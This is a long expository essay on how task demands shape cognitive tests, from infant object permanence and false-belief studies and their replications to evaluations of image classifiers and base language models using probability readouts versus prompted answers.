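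On 11 transitive inference questions, Dhole's two small models got 1 and 4 right. Before concluding from such scores that a model can't make the inference, a tester should follow Bryant and Trabasso and check whether it can repeat the facts in the question.

### The toy under the cloth

Piaget's most famous claim about infants concerned object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. He showed infants a toy and then covered it with a cloth. Most infants younger than about eight months did not try to lift the cloth, even if they had been reaching for the toy a moment earlier. Piaget concluded that for these infants the toy no longer existed.

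To find the hidden toy, an infant needs object permanence, but must also plan to move one object to get another and control both hands well enough to do it. Researchers can avoid the planning and motor demands by measuring looking instead, as in the puppet shows with floating objects that Firestone describes.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman did this with five-month-olds in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985). A screen lay flat on a table and swung up like a drawbridge, turning 180 degrees until it lay flat on the other side. The infants watched it swing back and forth until they became bored and looked less. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen hid it from the infants.

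In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, the experimenters secretly removed the box, and the screen kept going through the full 180 degrees. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already grown tired of that same movement. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, they did not look longer at the full swing. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

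### What longer looking shows

Marshall Haith disagreed in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?* (1998). He thought psychologists were too quick to credit infants with reasoning when something simpler would explain their looking. An infant that looks longer at one event than another has noticed some difference between them, but not necessarily that one is impossible. For example, the sight of the box might leave a brief trace in the infant's visual system. A screen moving through that trace could attract attention even if the infant did not know the box was still there.

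In 2000, Richard Bogartz and colleagues proposed that infants in the drawbridge experiment may have looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar. Infants usually prefer to look at new things, which is why their preference for the full swing had seemed so impressive. But they sometimes prefer to see an event again if they have not finished taking it in. Bogartz and colleagues varied both what infants watched beforehand and what they saw in the test, and found that familiarity could explain the results without assuming that infants knew about the hidden object.

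If familiarity with the earlier events explains the effect, the effect should disappear when there are no earlier events. Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner tested this in 2004 by showing four-month-olds, without any familiarisation, a wide object disappearing completely behind a screen too narrow to hide it. The infants still looked longer than when the screen was wide enough. This is good evidence against Bogartz's explanation as a general account of such results, although it doesn't show that he was wrong about the drawbridge. It also doesn't fully answer Haith, because a lingering trace of a wide object might also look odd behind a narrow screen.

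Small details can greatly affect the results of this kind of experiment. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle up a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original researchers replied that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

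### Looking without reaching

Even if five-month-olds know that the toy still exists, they don't search for it until they are about eight months old. One possible reason is that they can't plan the two steps of moving the cloth and then taking the toy. Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested this in 1997. They taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel or push a button to get a toy, and then put either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of it. Both screens required the same action from the infants, but they did it more often when they could see the toy.

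Difficulty with planning therefore cannot fully explain why infants fail to reach for hidden objects. Munakata and colleagues suggested that infants have a weak memory of a hidden object, which gets stronger with age and experience. A weak memory may be enough to make them look longer when something unexpected happens, but not enough to make them reach. In their computer simulations, a simulated infant developed the ability to anticipate that an object would reappear well before it developed the ability to reach for it.

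On this view, object permanence comes in degrees, so there is no single age at which infants acquire it. The looking test and the reaching test require different amounts of it. This explains why infants usually succeed at younger ages on less demanding tests, without implying that the earlier success is false or that the later failure is misleading.

This explanation also fits a 1986 experiment in which Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object on one side, turned out the lights and removed it. In the dark, the infants reached more often towards the side where it had been. There was no cloth to move, and none in view to compete with a weak memory of the object. Because the test measured reaching, it also gave the looking experiments some support that did not depend on any interpretation of looking.

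Rachel Keen's review *Representation of Objects and Events* (2003) asks in its subtitle why infants look so smart and toddlers look so dumb. In one task it covers, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall stuck out above the screen to show where. To find the ball, the child only had to open the door beside the wall. Three-year-olds usually did so, but most two-year-olds guessed.

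Yet infants of a few months look longer when a ball seems to have passed through a wall. Two-year-olds open doors easily and have been finding hidden toys for more than a year, so neither clumsiness nor trouble remembering that the ball exists is a convincing explanation for why they choose the wrong door. Keen suggested that looking longer only requires a child to notice that something is wrong after seeing where the ball ended up, while opening the right door requires predicting where it will be. In 2003 Hood and colleagues found that children of two and a half also looked longer at an impossible result in a similar task, even though they searched in the wrong place.

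If Keen is right, the looking test is easier than the search test but also leaves out prediction, which is part of what many people would mean by knowing where a hidden object is. Prediction might be a task demand or part of the ability, depending on what the tester wants to know. A tester can leave it out when studying whether infants notice violations of physical laws, but not when studying whether children can use their knowledge to find things.

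### Dogs that followed the container

Psychologists have also given Piaget's hidden-object tasks to dogs. In the hardest version, the experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the reward there, and then shows the dog that the container is empty. The dog never sees the reward move, so it has to infer where the reward is. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that dogs often failed and that early researchers took this as evidence that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects.

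In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that the container contributed to dogs' failures. Dogs did worse when a container was used, even when they could see the reward being moved, because they followed the container instead of the reward. According to Voudouris and colleagues, studies using several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

The container could also make dogs look cleverer than they were. In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues examined earlier reports that dogs could pass the harder test, and found that dogs succeeded only when the container ended up next to the hiding place. Simply searching near the container could therefore produce a false success or a false failure, depending on where the experimenter left it.

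Dogs may well know that a hidden reward still exists but be unable to work out where it has gone if it is moved while hidden. The evidence for the first ability is better, and it should not count as evidence for the second.

### When children have to pass the harder test

In all three of Piaget's tasks, lighter demands lowered the age at which children seemed to succeed. Some four- and five-year-olds conserved number, four-year-olds chose correctly between B and D, and infants of four or five months looked longer when a hidden object seemed to have vanished. No single control could have checked all three results, because each control depended on somebody having thought of a particular way to pass without the ability. Changing the number of counters, for example, exposed the distracted children but could not show whether a pigeon was relying on its record of rewards.

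In *Origins and Development of Representational Systems in Early Childhood*, Campbell disputes that lighter tests are better, even with good controls. He argues that we can safely credit children with a kind of thought only when they manage it in difficult circumstances. For instance, before saying that a child can think about an object, we should have evidence that the child can do so when the object is absent. He applies Morgan's canon to young children as well as to animals, and sees the same caution in Piaget.

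Campbell has a point about absence, since a child who responds only to a visible toy has not shown any knowledge of hidden ones. But many difficulties in a task have nothing to do with the thinking it is meant to test. A test of object permanence has to hide the toy, but it doesn't have to use a cloth that a five-month-old can't remove. A tester who wants a demanding test should be able to explain why each demand is necessary.

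## False-belief tests with children and infants

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi still believes the chocolate is there. A child who says "the drawer" is answering as if Maxi knew about the move.

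Each child saw two stories of this kind. According to the original abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object was at the start.

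The belief has to be false for the test to work. If the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, a child could predict where Maxi would look from knowing its location, without thinking about Maxi's mind. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers had pointed this out in 1978, in reply to Premack and Woodruff's question about chimpanzees.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for use with autistic children. Sally leaves something in her basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Four-year-olds usually pass. Most three-year-olds fail, and they choose the object's real location too consistently to be guessing. This version of the test became the standard one, and researchers have since given written versions of it to language models.

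The dispute about this failure resembles the one about Piaget's tasks. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes two camps. Empiricists think children acquire the concept of belief at about four. Nativists think they have it much earlier, and that three-year-olds fail because they lack the attention and self-control the test requires.

### Why Bloom and German wanted to abandon the test

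Bloom and German (2000) argued in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that psychologists should stop using the task to test for theory of mind. Their first reason was that it demands too much besides theory of mind. The child has to follow what two characters do, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both hiding places. The child must also understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

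Even a child who remembers the story and understands the question has to hold back the true location. People usually point to where a thing is, and beliefs are usually true, so expecting Sally to go to the object's real location is normally a good guess. Experimenters ask control questions such as "Where is the chocolate now?" to check memory and basic understanding. But the correct answer to that question is the true location, so the question can't test whether the child can hold that answer back.

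Other researchers had built tests with similar demands that didn't involve beliefs. In one, the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. In another, a child sees a marble go into a box, and then a screen hides the box and a basket. The experimenter puts copies of the box and basket in front of the screen, moves a second marble from the copied box to the copied basket, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail both tests.

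Older autistic children pass both tests but still fail the false-belief test, which suggests that they have a particular difficulty with false beliefs. The same conclusion doesn't follow for three-year-olds, who fail all three. But their failures on the other two tests don't show that they understand belief. As Bloom and German accept, three-year-olds might lack the concept and also be unable to cope with the test.

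Bloom and German's second reason was that children reason about minds in many ways that have nothing to do with false beliefs. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf while their parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been absent. Three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the false-belief test, but three-year-olds are far better at pretending, conversing and understanding what others are doing, so the test misses large differences between the two groups.

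Bloom and German concluded that failing a false-belief test reveals little about a child's concepts but that passing is informative. However, Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) discuss the possibility that four-year-olds pass without understanding belief. For example, a child might reason that Sally was away and will therefore look in the wrong place. With only two hiding places, this reasoning leads to the right answer.

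Researchers can check this by keeping the story but letting the character know the truth, just as Moore and Frye had the naughty teddy change the number of counters. Four- and five-year-olds do surprisingly badly on some of these true-belief tests, which seemed to support the sceptics. But *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) found that the errors disappeared after certain changes to the task. The children may have been puzzled that an adult would ask such an obvious question. If so, a control that researchers introduced to detect overattribution had added a task demand of its own.

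### Which changes to the test helped, and at what age

By the late 1990s researchers had tried so many versions of the false-belief test that people could find a study to support almost any view. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined the usable data from 143 of the 178 studies reported in 77 articles, covering 591 test conditions and more than 4,000 children.

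For their main analysis, they used 362 conditions in which children judged someone else's belief and nearly all of them answered the control questions correctly. They fitted this equation to the scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

Here p is the proportion of correct answers, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, so children get half the questions right. Each extra year multiplies the odds by about 2.9. Children younger than about three and a half did worse than chance, and those aged four and over did better than chance.

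Scores stayed about the same across many changes to the task, including whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what he would think, and whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person. Children were also just as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs as at judging someone else's. When they expected crayons in a crayon box and found sweets, the younger ones said afterwards that they had expected sweets.

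Four changes to the task raised scores:

- somebody moves the object in order to trick the character
- the child makes the switch
- the experimenter states or draws what the character believes
- the object has gone by the time the experimenter asks the question, so there is no true location to hold back

Any one of these would raise a score of 50 per cent to about two-thirds. None of them helped younger children more than older ones, in the sense that each multiplied the odds of a right answer by about the same amount at every age. For removing the object, the multiplier was 2.17. Applying it to the overall curve gives:

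| Age | Score on the overall curve | Score with odds multiplied by 2.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 51% |
| 3 years 8 months | 50% | 68% |
| 4 years 8 months | 75% | 86% |

In percentage points, the two younger groups gain more than the oldest. But the three-year-olds only move from consistently giving the wrong answer to being right 51 per cent of the time, which is about what they would get by guessing.

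Wellman and colleagues argued that if the test hides an understanding that young children already have, making it easier should help them more than it helps older children and bring them above chance. Easier tests did neither. Even with the most helpful changes combined, their equations predicted success only from 40 months. They therefore concluded that children's understanding itself changes during the preschool years.

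No study had used all four helpful changes at once, so the best-case estimate was partly a statistical projection. One study used three of them with children of about 39 months, who got 14 of 38 questions right. Two groups, aged 30 and 36 months, stood out by getting more than 85 per cent right, but they could pass by repeating what they had just heard. Cookie Monster told them, "I think my cookie is in the red box", and they then had to say where he thought it was.

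The argument about age is weaker than it looks. Suppose all children from two to five understand false beliefs, but their ability to resist answering with what they know to be true grows steadily over those years. Making the true answer easier to resist would help children of every age, and older children would still do better because they would be better at resisting it. The results would look much like those that Wellman and colleagues found. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the analysis was methodologically useful but made no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind.

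Self-control is related to false-belief scores. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function, the group of skills that includes planning and holding back a response. The association was similar across cultures. But it doesn't show that self-control is merely a demand of the test, since children might also need it to learn about beliefs.

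Perner, Lang and Kloo, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tried to separate these possibilities with 56 children aged three to six. The children had to predict what a character with a false belief would do on some questions and explain what the character had done on others. Explaining should not require holding back the true location. Scores on both kinds of question correlated equally (0.65) with a card-sorting test of executive function. If holding back the location were the only link, the correlation should have been weaker for the explanations.

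Anyone who still blamed the test therefore had to find a version that two-year-olds or infants could pass.

### Infants who watched instead of answering

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Perner told children about a mouse called Sam who mistakenly thinks his cheese is still in its old box. Sam can come out of either of two exits, one by each box. Most of the younger three-year-olds looked at the exit by the old box, where Sam would go, but when the experimenter asked, they named the other one. Children under two years and eleven months neither looked at nor named the exit Sam would use.

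Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, dropped the story and the question. Infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reach into that box twice more. The toy then stayed in the green box, moved to a yellow box, or moved to the yellow box and back. The woman either saw all of this or missed the last move. She then reached into one of the boxes and stopped, and the experimenters timed how long the infants looked.

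| Where the woman thought the toy was | Where it really was | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
|---|---|---|
| Green box | Green box | Yellow box |
| Yellow box | Yellow box | Green box |
| Green box | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| Yellow box | Green box | Green box |

In all four conditions the infants looked longer when her reach did not match her belief, as if it surprised them. Infants who expected her to go to the toy would have shown the opposite pattern in the last two rows. Infants who expected her to repeat her earlier reaches would have looked longer when she reached into the yellow box in every condition. Each of the 56 infants saw only one final reach, so only seven saw each combination of condition and reach. The analysis excluded another 14 infants, mostly because they were inattentive or looked for an unusually long time.

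Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, suggested that the infants might instead have noticed only that the woman did not know where the toy was. Young children tend to expect an ignorant person to get things wrong, so the infants could have been surprised when she reached into the right box, even if they did not realize she believed the toy was in the other one.

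Southgate and colleagues therefore measured where children looked before the person acted. The children first watched two films that taught them a sequence. A woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each with a box in front of it. A puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up with a chime, and 1.75 seconds later she reached through the window by that box. In the next film, a phone rang and the woman turned away. The puppet then took the ball out of the scene, so its real location could not draw the children's eyes to either window. When the woman turned back and the windows lit up, 17 of 20 children aged about 25 months looked first at the window by the box where she would wrongly expect to find the ball. A split that uneven would happen by chance about three times in a thousand.

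The experimenters excluded 16 other children, 11 of whom had not looked at the correct window during the second training film. This was reasonable, because a child who isn't predicting what the woman will do can't show a prediction about her beliefs. The result therefore describes just over half of the children who took part.

### Easier questions for two- and three-year-olds

In looking tests, children aren't asked a question, so it is unclear whether toddlers can use what they seem to know. In 2013 Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts returned to a spoken test, but changed the standard version because they thought it kept interrupting children's efforts to follow the character's point of view. Instead of asking where a toy girl would look, they invited the child to take the doll and show what happened next. Three-year-olds could pass this streamlined version.

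In 2016, Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Baillargeon tested children aged two and a half. In their story, Emma puts an apple in one of two containers and leaves, and her brother takes it away. They suspected that producing an answer was too much for a toddler who was already keeping track of the story, so they included two practice questions before the test question. After both practice questions, the children did better than chance. They failed when the practice was less suitable, or when the apple was still there to tempt them.

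Setoh and colleagues named two demands, predicted that toddlers would pass only if both were light, and tested each separately, which is close to what Wellman and colleagues had called for fifteen years earlier. Another group repeated the study with 33-month-olds in 2019, and those children passed too. However, a toddler could also answer correctly by naming the last place the apple had been, since that was Emma's container, and practice might make this easier as well. A version in which Emma watches her brother take the apple would help to show whether toddlers were doing this or tracking her belief.

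### Behaviour rules and low-level novelty

In 2005 Perner and Ted Ruffman raised the behaviour-reading objection, familiar from the chimpanzee experiments, against Onishi and Baillargeon. Infants might have learned a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Such a rule would explain the results in all four conditions, and also those from the film with the ball, as Southgate and colleagues accepted.

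Onishi and Baillargeon had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that an infant using the rule would still have to keep track of what the woman had seen, distinguish it from what the infant had seen, and use it to predict her behaviour. They also cited their own work in which infants seemed to predict where a person would search even when the person had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its place from other clues. A rule about where people last saw things does not explain those predictions. A sceptic could add another rule, but as the list of rules grows, it becomes simpler to suppose that the infant attributes beliefs.

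Perner and Ruffman had a better point about the range of the evidence. They accepted that four-year-olds understand false belief because those children pass "in a variety of belief-inducing situations". Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tried to meet this standard with 18-month-olds by testing false beliefs about what an object is rather than where it is, and reported that infants succeeded on this test too.

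In 2014 Cecilia Heyes proposed an explanation that did not even require behaviour rules. She attributed the results to colours, shapes and movements, which hold infants' attention longer when they differ from what came earlier in the experiment, and she later explained the results from the apes' films in the same way. Distraction could also affect where infants look. A toddler who was distracted by the ringing phone and missed the puppet taking the ball would look where the ball had been when the phone rang, which was the correct window in both of Southgate and colleagues' films.

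The trick-blindfold study with 18-month-olds is harder for Heyes to explain, but her general claim about looking is probably half right. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies and found that infants respond both to how new a scene looks and to how new its meaning is. Psychologists therefore can't assume that longer looking is only a response to colours and shapes, but they can't ignore colours and shapes either. Because this finding is an average over studies, it doesn't settle how to explain the infants' looking in the watermelon study.

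Some psychologists take a position between the two camps. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy describe a two-system theory. One system is fast, appears early and tracks simple relations between people and things. The other develops later, depends on language and executive function, and deals with beliefs proper. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) defend another intermediate position, in which children reach a full understanding of belief in several steps. Both positions allow the infant results to be genuine without implying that infants understand belief as four-year-olds do.

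### Replications

Other laboratories began to repeat the infant studies, often as the starting point for their own experiments. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, gave infants of about 18 months two kinds of test. In one, a woman left a toy tiger in a box, a second experimenter moved it to another box while she was out, and she came back and tugged at the empty box. Fifty-nine of the 94 infants helped her by going to the box that now held the tiger. As in the original study, this was more than expected by chance.

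The infants may have understood that she wrongly believed the tiger was in the first box, or only that she wanted it and didn't know where it was. The looking-time tests could separate these explanations, because an infant who thinks someone is merely ignorant has no reason to expect that person to choose one box over the other. In two large samples, Powell and colleagues found no sign that infants expected a particular choice. They suggested that 18-month-olds may keep track of who knows what without consistently representing what people falsely believe.

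Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, repeated the test with the ball and the two windows. Their first experiment included 48 children aged about two and three, but 27 of them did not look at the correct window in the second training film. The final analysis included only 20 children, 7 of whom looked first at the correct window in the test. If 70 per cent of such children look there first, 7 or fewer of 20 would do so in only about one in 800 experiments.

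Unlike the children in the original study, those children had each watched three different films. So Schuwerk and colleagues ran a preregistered second experiment that followed the original more closely. The replication failed again with 78 children aged 25 months but succeeded with 115 adults. The adult result suggests that adults could understand the films, though toddlers perhaps could not. During training, many participants in every group, including the adults, did not anticipate what the woman would do. Schuwerk and colleagues warned that this severely limits what anyone can conclude about beliefs.

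Southgate and Csibra then took part in a replication, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). It found that only about half of the children looked at the correct window even when they didn't need to consider any beliefs. Children who did seem to anticipate the woman's actions stopped doing so when she had a false belief. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for testing whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. Two-year-olds may still understand them, but this conclusion removes one of the main reasons for thinking they do.

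### When a different procedure is a good explanation

In 2018 Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate replied that the failed replications differed from the original studies in ways that could explain the failures. Powell and colleagues, for instance, took some advice from the original researchers but changed the appearance of the display and showed each infant more than one outcome. It was reasonable to suspect that such differences mattered, because infants get bored and distracted easily, and small details can greatly change where they look, as happened with the bouncing climber.

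The reply that a replication differed from the original can be tested if someone names the difference and predicts that removing it will bring back the original result. Schuwerk and colleagues tested one such difference by moving from three films to a closer copy of the original, but the result did not return. Another group tested the effect of adding spoken narration, and the original looking pattern still did not appear, according to FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, an entry in a register of replications. Setoh and colleagues made the same kind of prediction about practice questions, and it proved correct.

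Explaining a failure by a difference in procedure becomes an excuse when people propose a new difference after every failure without testing whether it matters, or when they consider such differences only for failures. The positive infant studies also differed greatly in procedure, and defenders such as Scott and Baillargeon counted this variety as evidence of a general ability. They can't easily claim both that infants succeed across many different situations and that a small change to the display makes them fail.

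A defender could answer that the ability is general but the measurements are fragile. This is possible, since a test that often misses an ability can still be right whenever it detects one. But then the defender should be able to predict which set-ups will work. Two of the original researchers had the chance to choose the set-up for the windows test, and the children still did not anticipate reliably.

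### The ManyBabies 2 study

Researchers on both sides then agreed on a test before seeing any results. Their project, ManyBabies 2, is a collaboration among many laboratories, and its authors include Baillargeon as well as Schuwerk and Kampis. It was a registered report, which means that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the main data. Agreeing on the procedure in advance makes it much harder for either side to blame it for an unwelcome result.

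Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, studied a simpler question than false belief: whether people look to different places depending on whether a character knows where something is. The team first ran pilot studies to make sure that their films got toddlers to anticipate what a character would do, which had been the main problem with the earlier films. They then tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' looks differed clearly between knowledge and ignorance, but the toddlers' looks did not differ in the way the team had predicted.

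With 521 toddlers tested, their failure is unlikely to be due to chance unless the effect is small. Toddlers in the pilots had anticipated a character's actions, so the failure can't simply mean that toddlers never predict what someone will do. The team left open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or whether something limited their performance.

Other evidence suggests that toddlers have some understanding of ignorance. The two-year-olds O'Neill studied adjusted their requests to what their parents had seen, and Powell and colleagues fully replicated another study in which two-year-olds were sensitive to what someone did not know. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) also reports that 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" when they heard the words and preferred the more certain speaker.

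Psychologists had adopted looking tests because these seemed to demand less of children than answering or acting. But a toddler watching a film has to keep track of a stranger's knowledge and look in the right place within a second or two, with no reason to care what happens. A child who wants a toy from a parent has more time and a good reason to think about what the parent knows. If time and motivation explain the difference in results, toddlers should do better when the film gives them more time, or when the character's ignorance affects something the toddlers want.

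ManyBabies 2 did not test false belief, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original infant findings. The team suggested next testing whether adults' anticipatory looks distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and investigating what caused the toddlers' results.

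## Language models tested with lighter task demands

Infants did better on some tests once psychologists stopped requiring them to speak or reach. Since about 2020, several cognitive scientists have argued that machines should also be tested with lighter task demands.

Firestone made this case in 2020, mostly for programs that recognise images. He proposed three guidelines for a species-fair comparison between people and machines, and drew each from an experiment.

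The first is to give the machine human limits. Human eyes lose fine detail that image-recognition programs keep, which may be why tiny changes that people cannot see can make a program call a photograph of a cat a dog. Such errors had seemed to show that programs process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked also made the cat look doglike to people, at least when they saw it only briefly.

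The second is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.

The third is to fit the task to each kind of subject, because a task fitted to only one can make two kinds look more different than they are. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks below a certain size. Programs' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a program instead, its accuracy collapsed too.

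Some differences between people and machines remain when both are tested fairly. Kim and colleagues trained nine programs to say whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them did little or no better than chance. People find this easy, and people and programs had the same two answers to choose from. The third guideline is the easiest to abuse, because a researcher can keep adjusting the task until the machine passes. Macphail's critics made the same complaint about tests of animals.

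In 2023 the developmental psychologist Michael Frank extended the argument to language models. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he called for testing them carefully and incrementally, with the methods psychologists use on children.

### Asking a question or reading off a probability

Researchers can test a language model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, a method that has no equivalent for children. For example, to test whether a model has learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb, they can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". They can also ask the model which word should come next, but then it has to process a question about language as well as the grammar. Linguists call such an answer a metalinguistic judgement.

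Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models questions with reading off the probabilities they assign to text. They tested six models on four tasks, such as choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and worded the questions in three ways. Reading off probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers also agreed less with their probabilities as the tasks and questions became less like next-word prediction.

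Hu and Levy suggested that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences, while the models' answers to questions are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had denied that the distinction applies to language models. People can often correct a mistake if they have more time, but a language model makes the same calculation however much time it has, so he concluded that its failures are failures of competence.

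Katzir is right about a single calculation, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes a new calculation for every word and can use what it has already written. Hu and Levy pointed out that errors sometimes disappear when a model writes out its reasoning, or when the prompt includes examples.

Their own proposal also has a difficulty. A model's answer to a question also comes from its probabilities for the words that follow the question, so both methods measure the same kind of quantity in different contexts. Which one measures competence depends on the ability being studied. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can explain grammar to a student, answering questions is part of that ability.

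### The demand gap in 13 base models

Hu and Frank went on to test in 2024 whether heavier task demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to do with younger children. They used 13 models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral), with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All were weak by today's standards, and all were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

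Hu and Frank compared a heavier and a lighter test of each of four abilities:

| Ability | Example | Heavier demands | Lighter demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete the grid: 593, 892, 197 / 847, 143, 542 / 122, 527, ? | Write the answer | Choose from a set of answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one |
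| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage about breakfast outdoors that ends "the lack of" (coffee) | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Answer a question about which is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

In the grid, each row has the same middle digit, and the first and last digits are the same three in a different order, so the answer is 823. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. In the choice tests, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it a list of the answers, and counted the most probable as its choice.

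For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, they measured the demand gap in log odds instead of percentage points:

demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of right answers on the lighter test and p₂ the share on the heavier one. Suppose a small model gets 80 per cent right on the lighter test and 50 per cent on the heavier. Its odds of being right are 4 to 1 on the first and 1 to 1 on the second, so the gap is ln 4 − ln 1, or 1.39. If a larger model gets 90 and 85 per cent, its gap is 0.46. For word prediction, the gap was the difference in the log probability of the correct word between the two tests.

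The lighter tests generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank tested whether the effect of the test method depended on model size. This interaction was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning.

The Pythia models were an exception, as their gap barely changed with size on either reasoning task or on grammar. Hu and Frank suggested that this might be because they were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. On grammar, the gap was also fairly flat for the two OLMo models. Both families did little better than guessing on the heavier test, which asked them about the sentences, so the larger models did not narrow the gap by improving on it.

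Hu and Frank also tested ten saved copies of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. They used only the analogical reasoning and word prediction tasks, because even the finished model did badly on the heavier versions of the other two. In both tasks, the model did well on the lighter version earlier in training, so a researcher who used only the heavier version would have dated the ability later. In word prediction, the probability of the correct last word soon levelled off at a high value when the researchers read it directly, but kept rising steadily when they asked the model for the word.

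Wellman and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern in children's false-belief scores and did not find it.

### Whether the gap reveals a hidden ability

A model can have a large demand gap even when the heavier test hides no ability. Suppose a model can't do the coat problem at all. It would get 50 per cent right by guessing between two answers, but might get 2 per cent if it had to write an answer, which gives a demand gap of 3.89. A better model that gets 90 per cent by choosing and 70 per cent by writing has a gap of only 1.35.

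Something like this may have happened with reflective reasoning. The small models were slightly more likely to give the right answer than the tempting one, but much more likely to write something else. Larger models were much more likely to give the tempting answer. A model that doesn't process the problem well enough to favor the tempting answer can therefore look more reflective on a choice test than one that does. Pythia 1B's gap was infinite, which happens when a model gets no answers right on one of the tests, so Hu and Frank had to leave it off their graph.

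The grammar results avoid this problem, because both methods involve choosing between two sentences, so guessing gets 50 per cent on either. But they are the weakest of the three significant results, and two of the five families did not show the pattern. The word-prediction results are statistically stronger but less surprising, since these models are trained to predict the next word.

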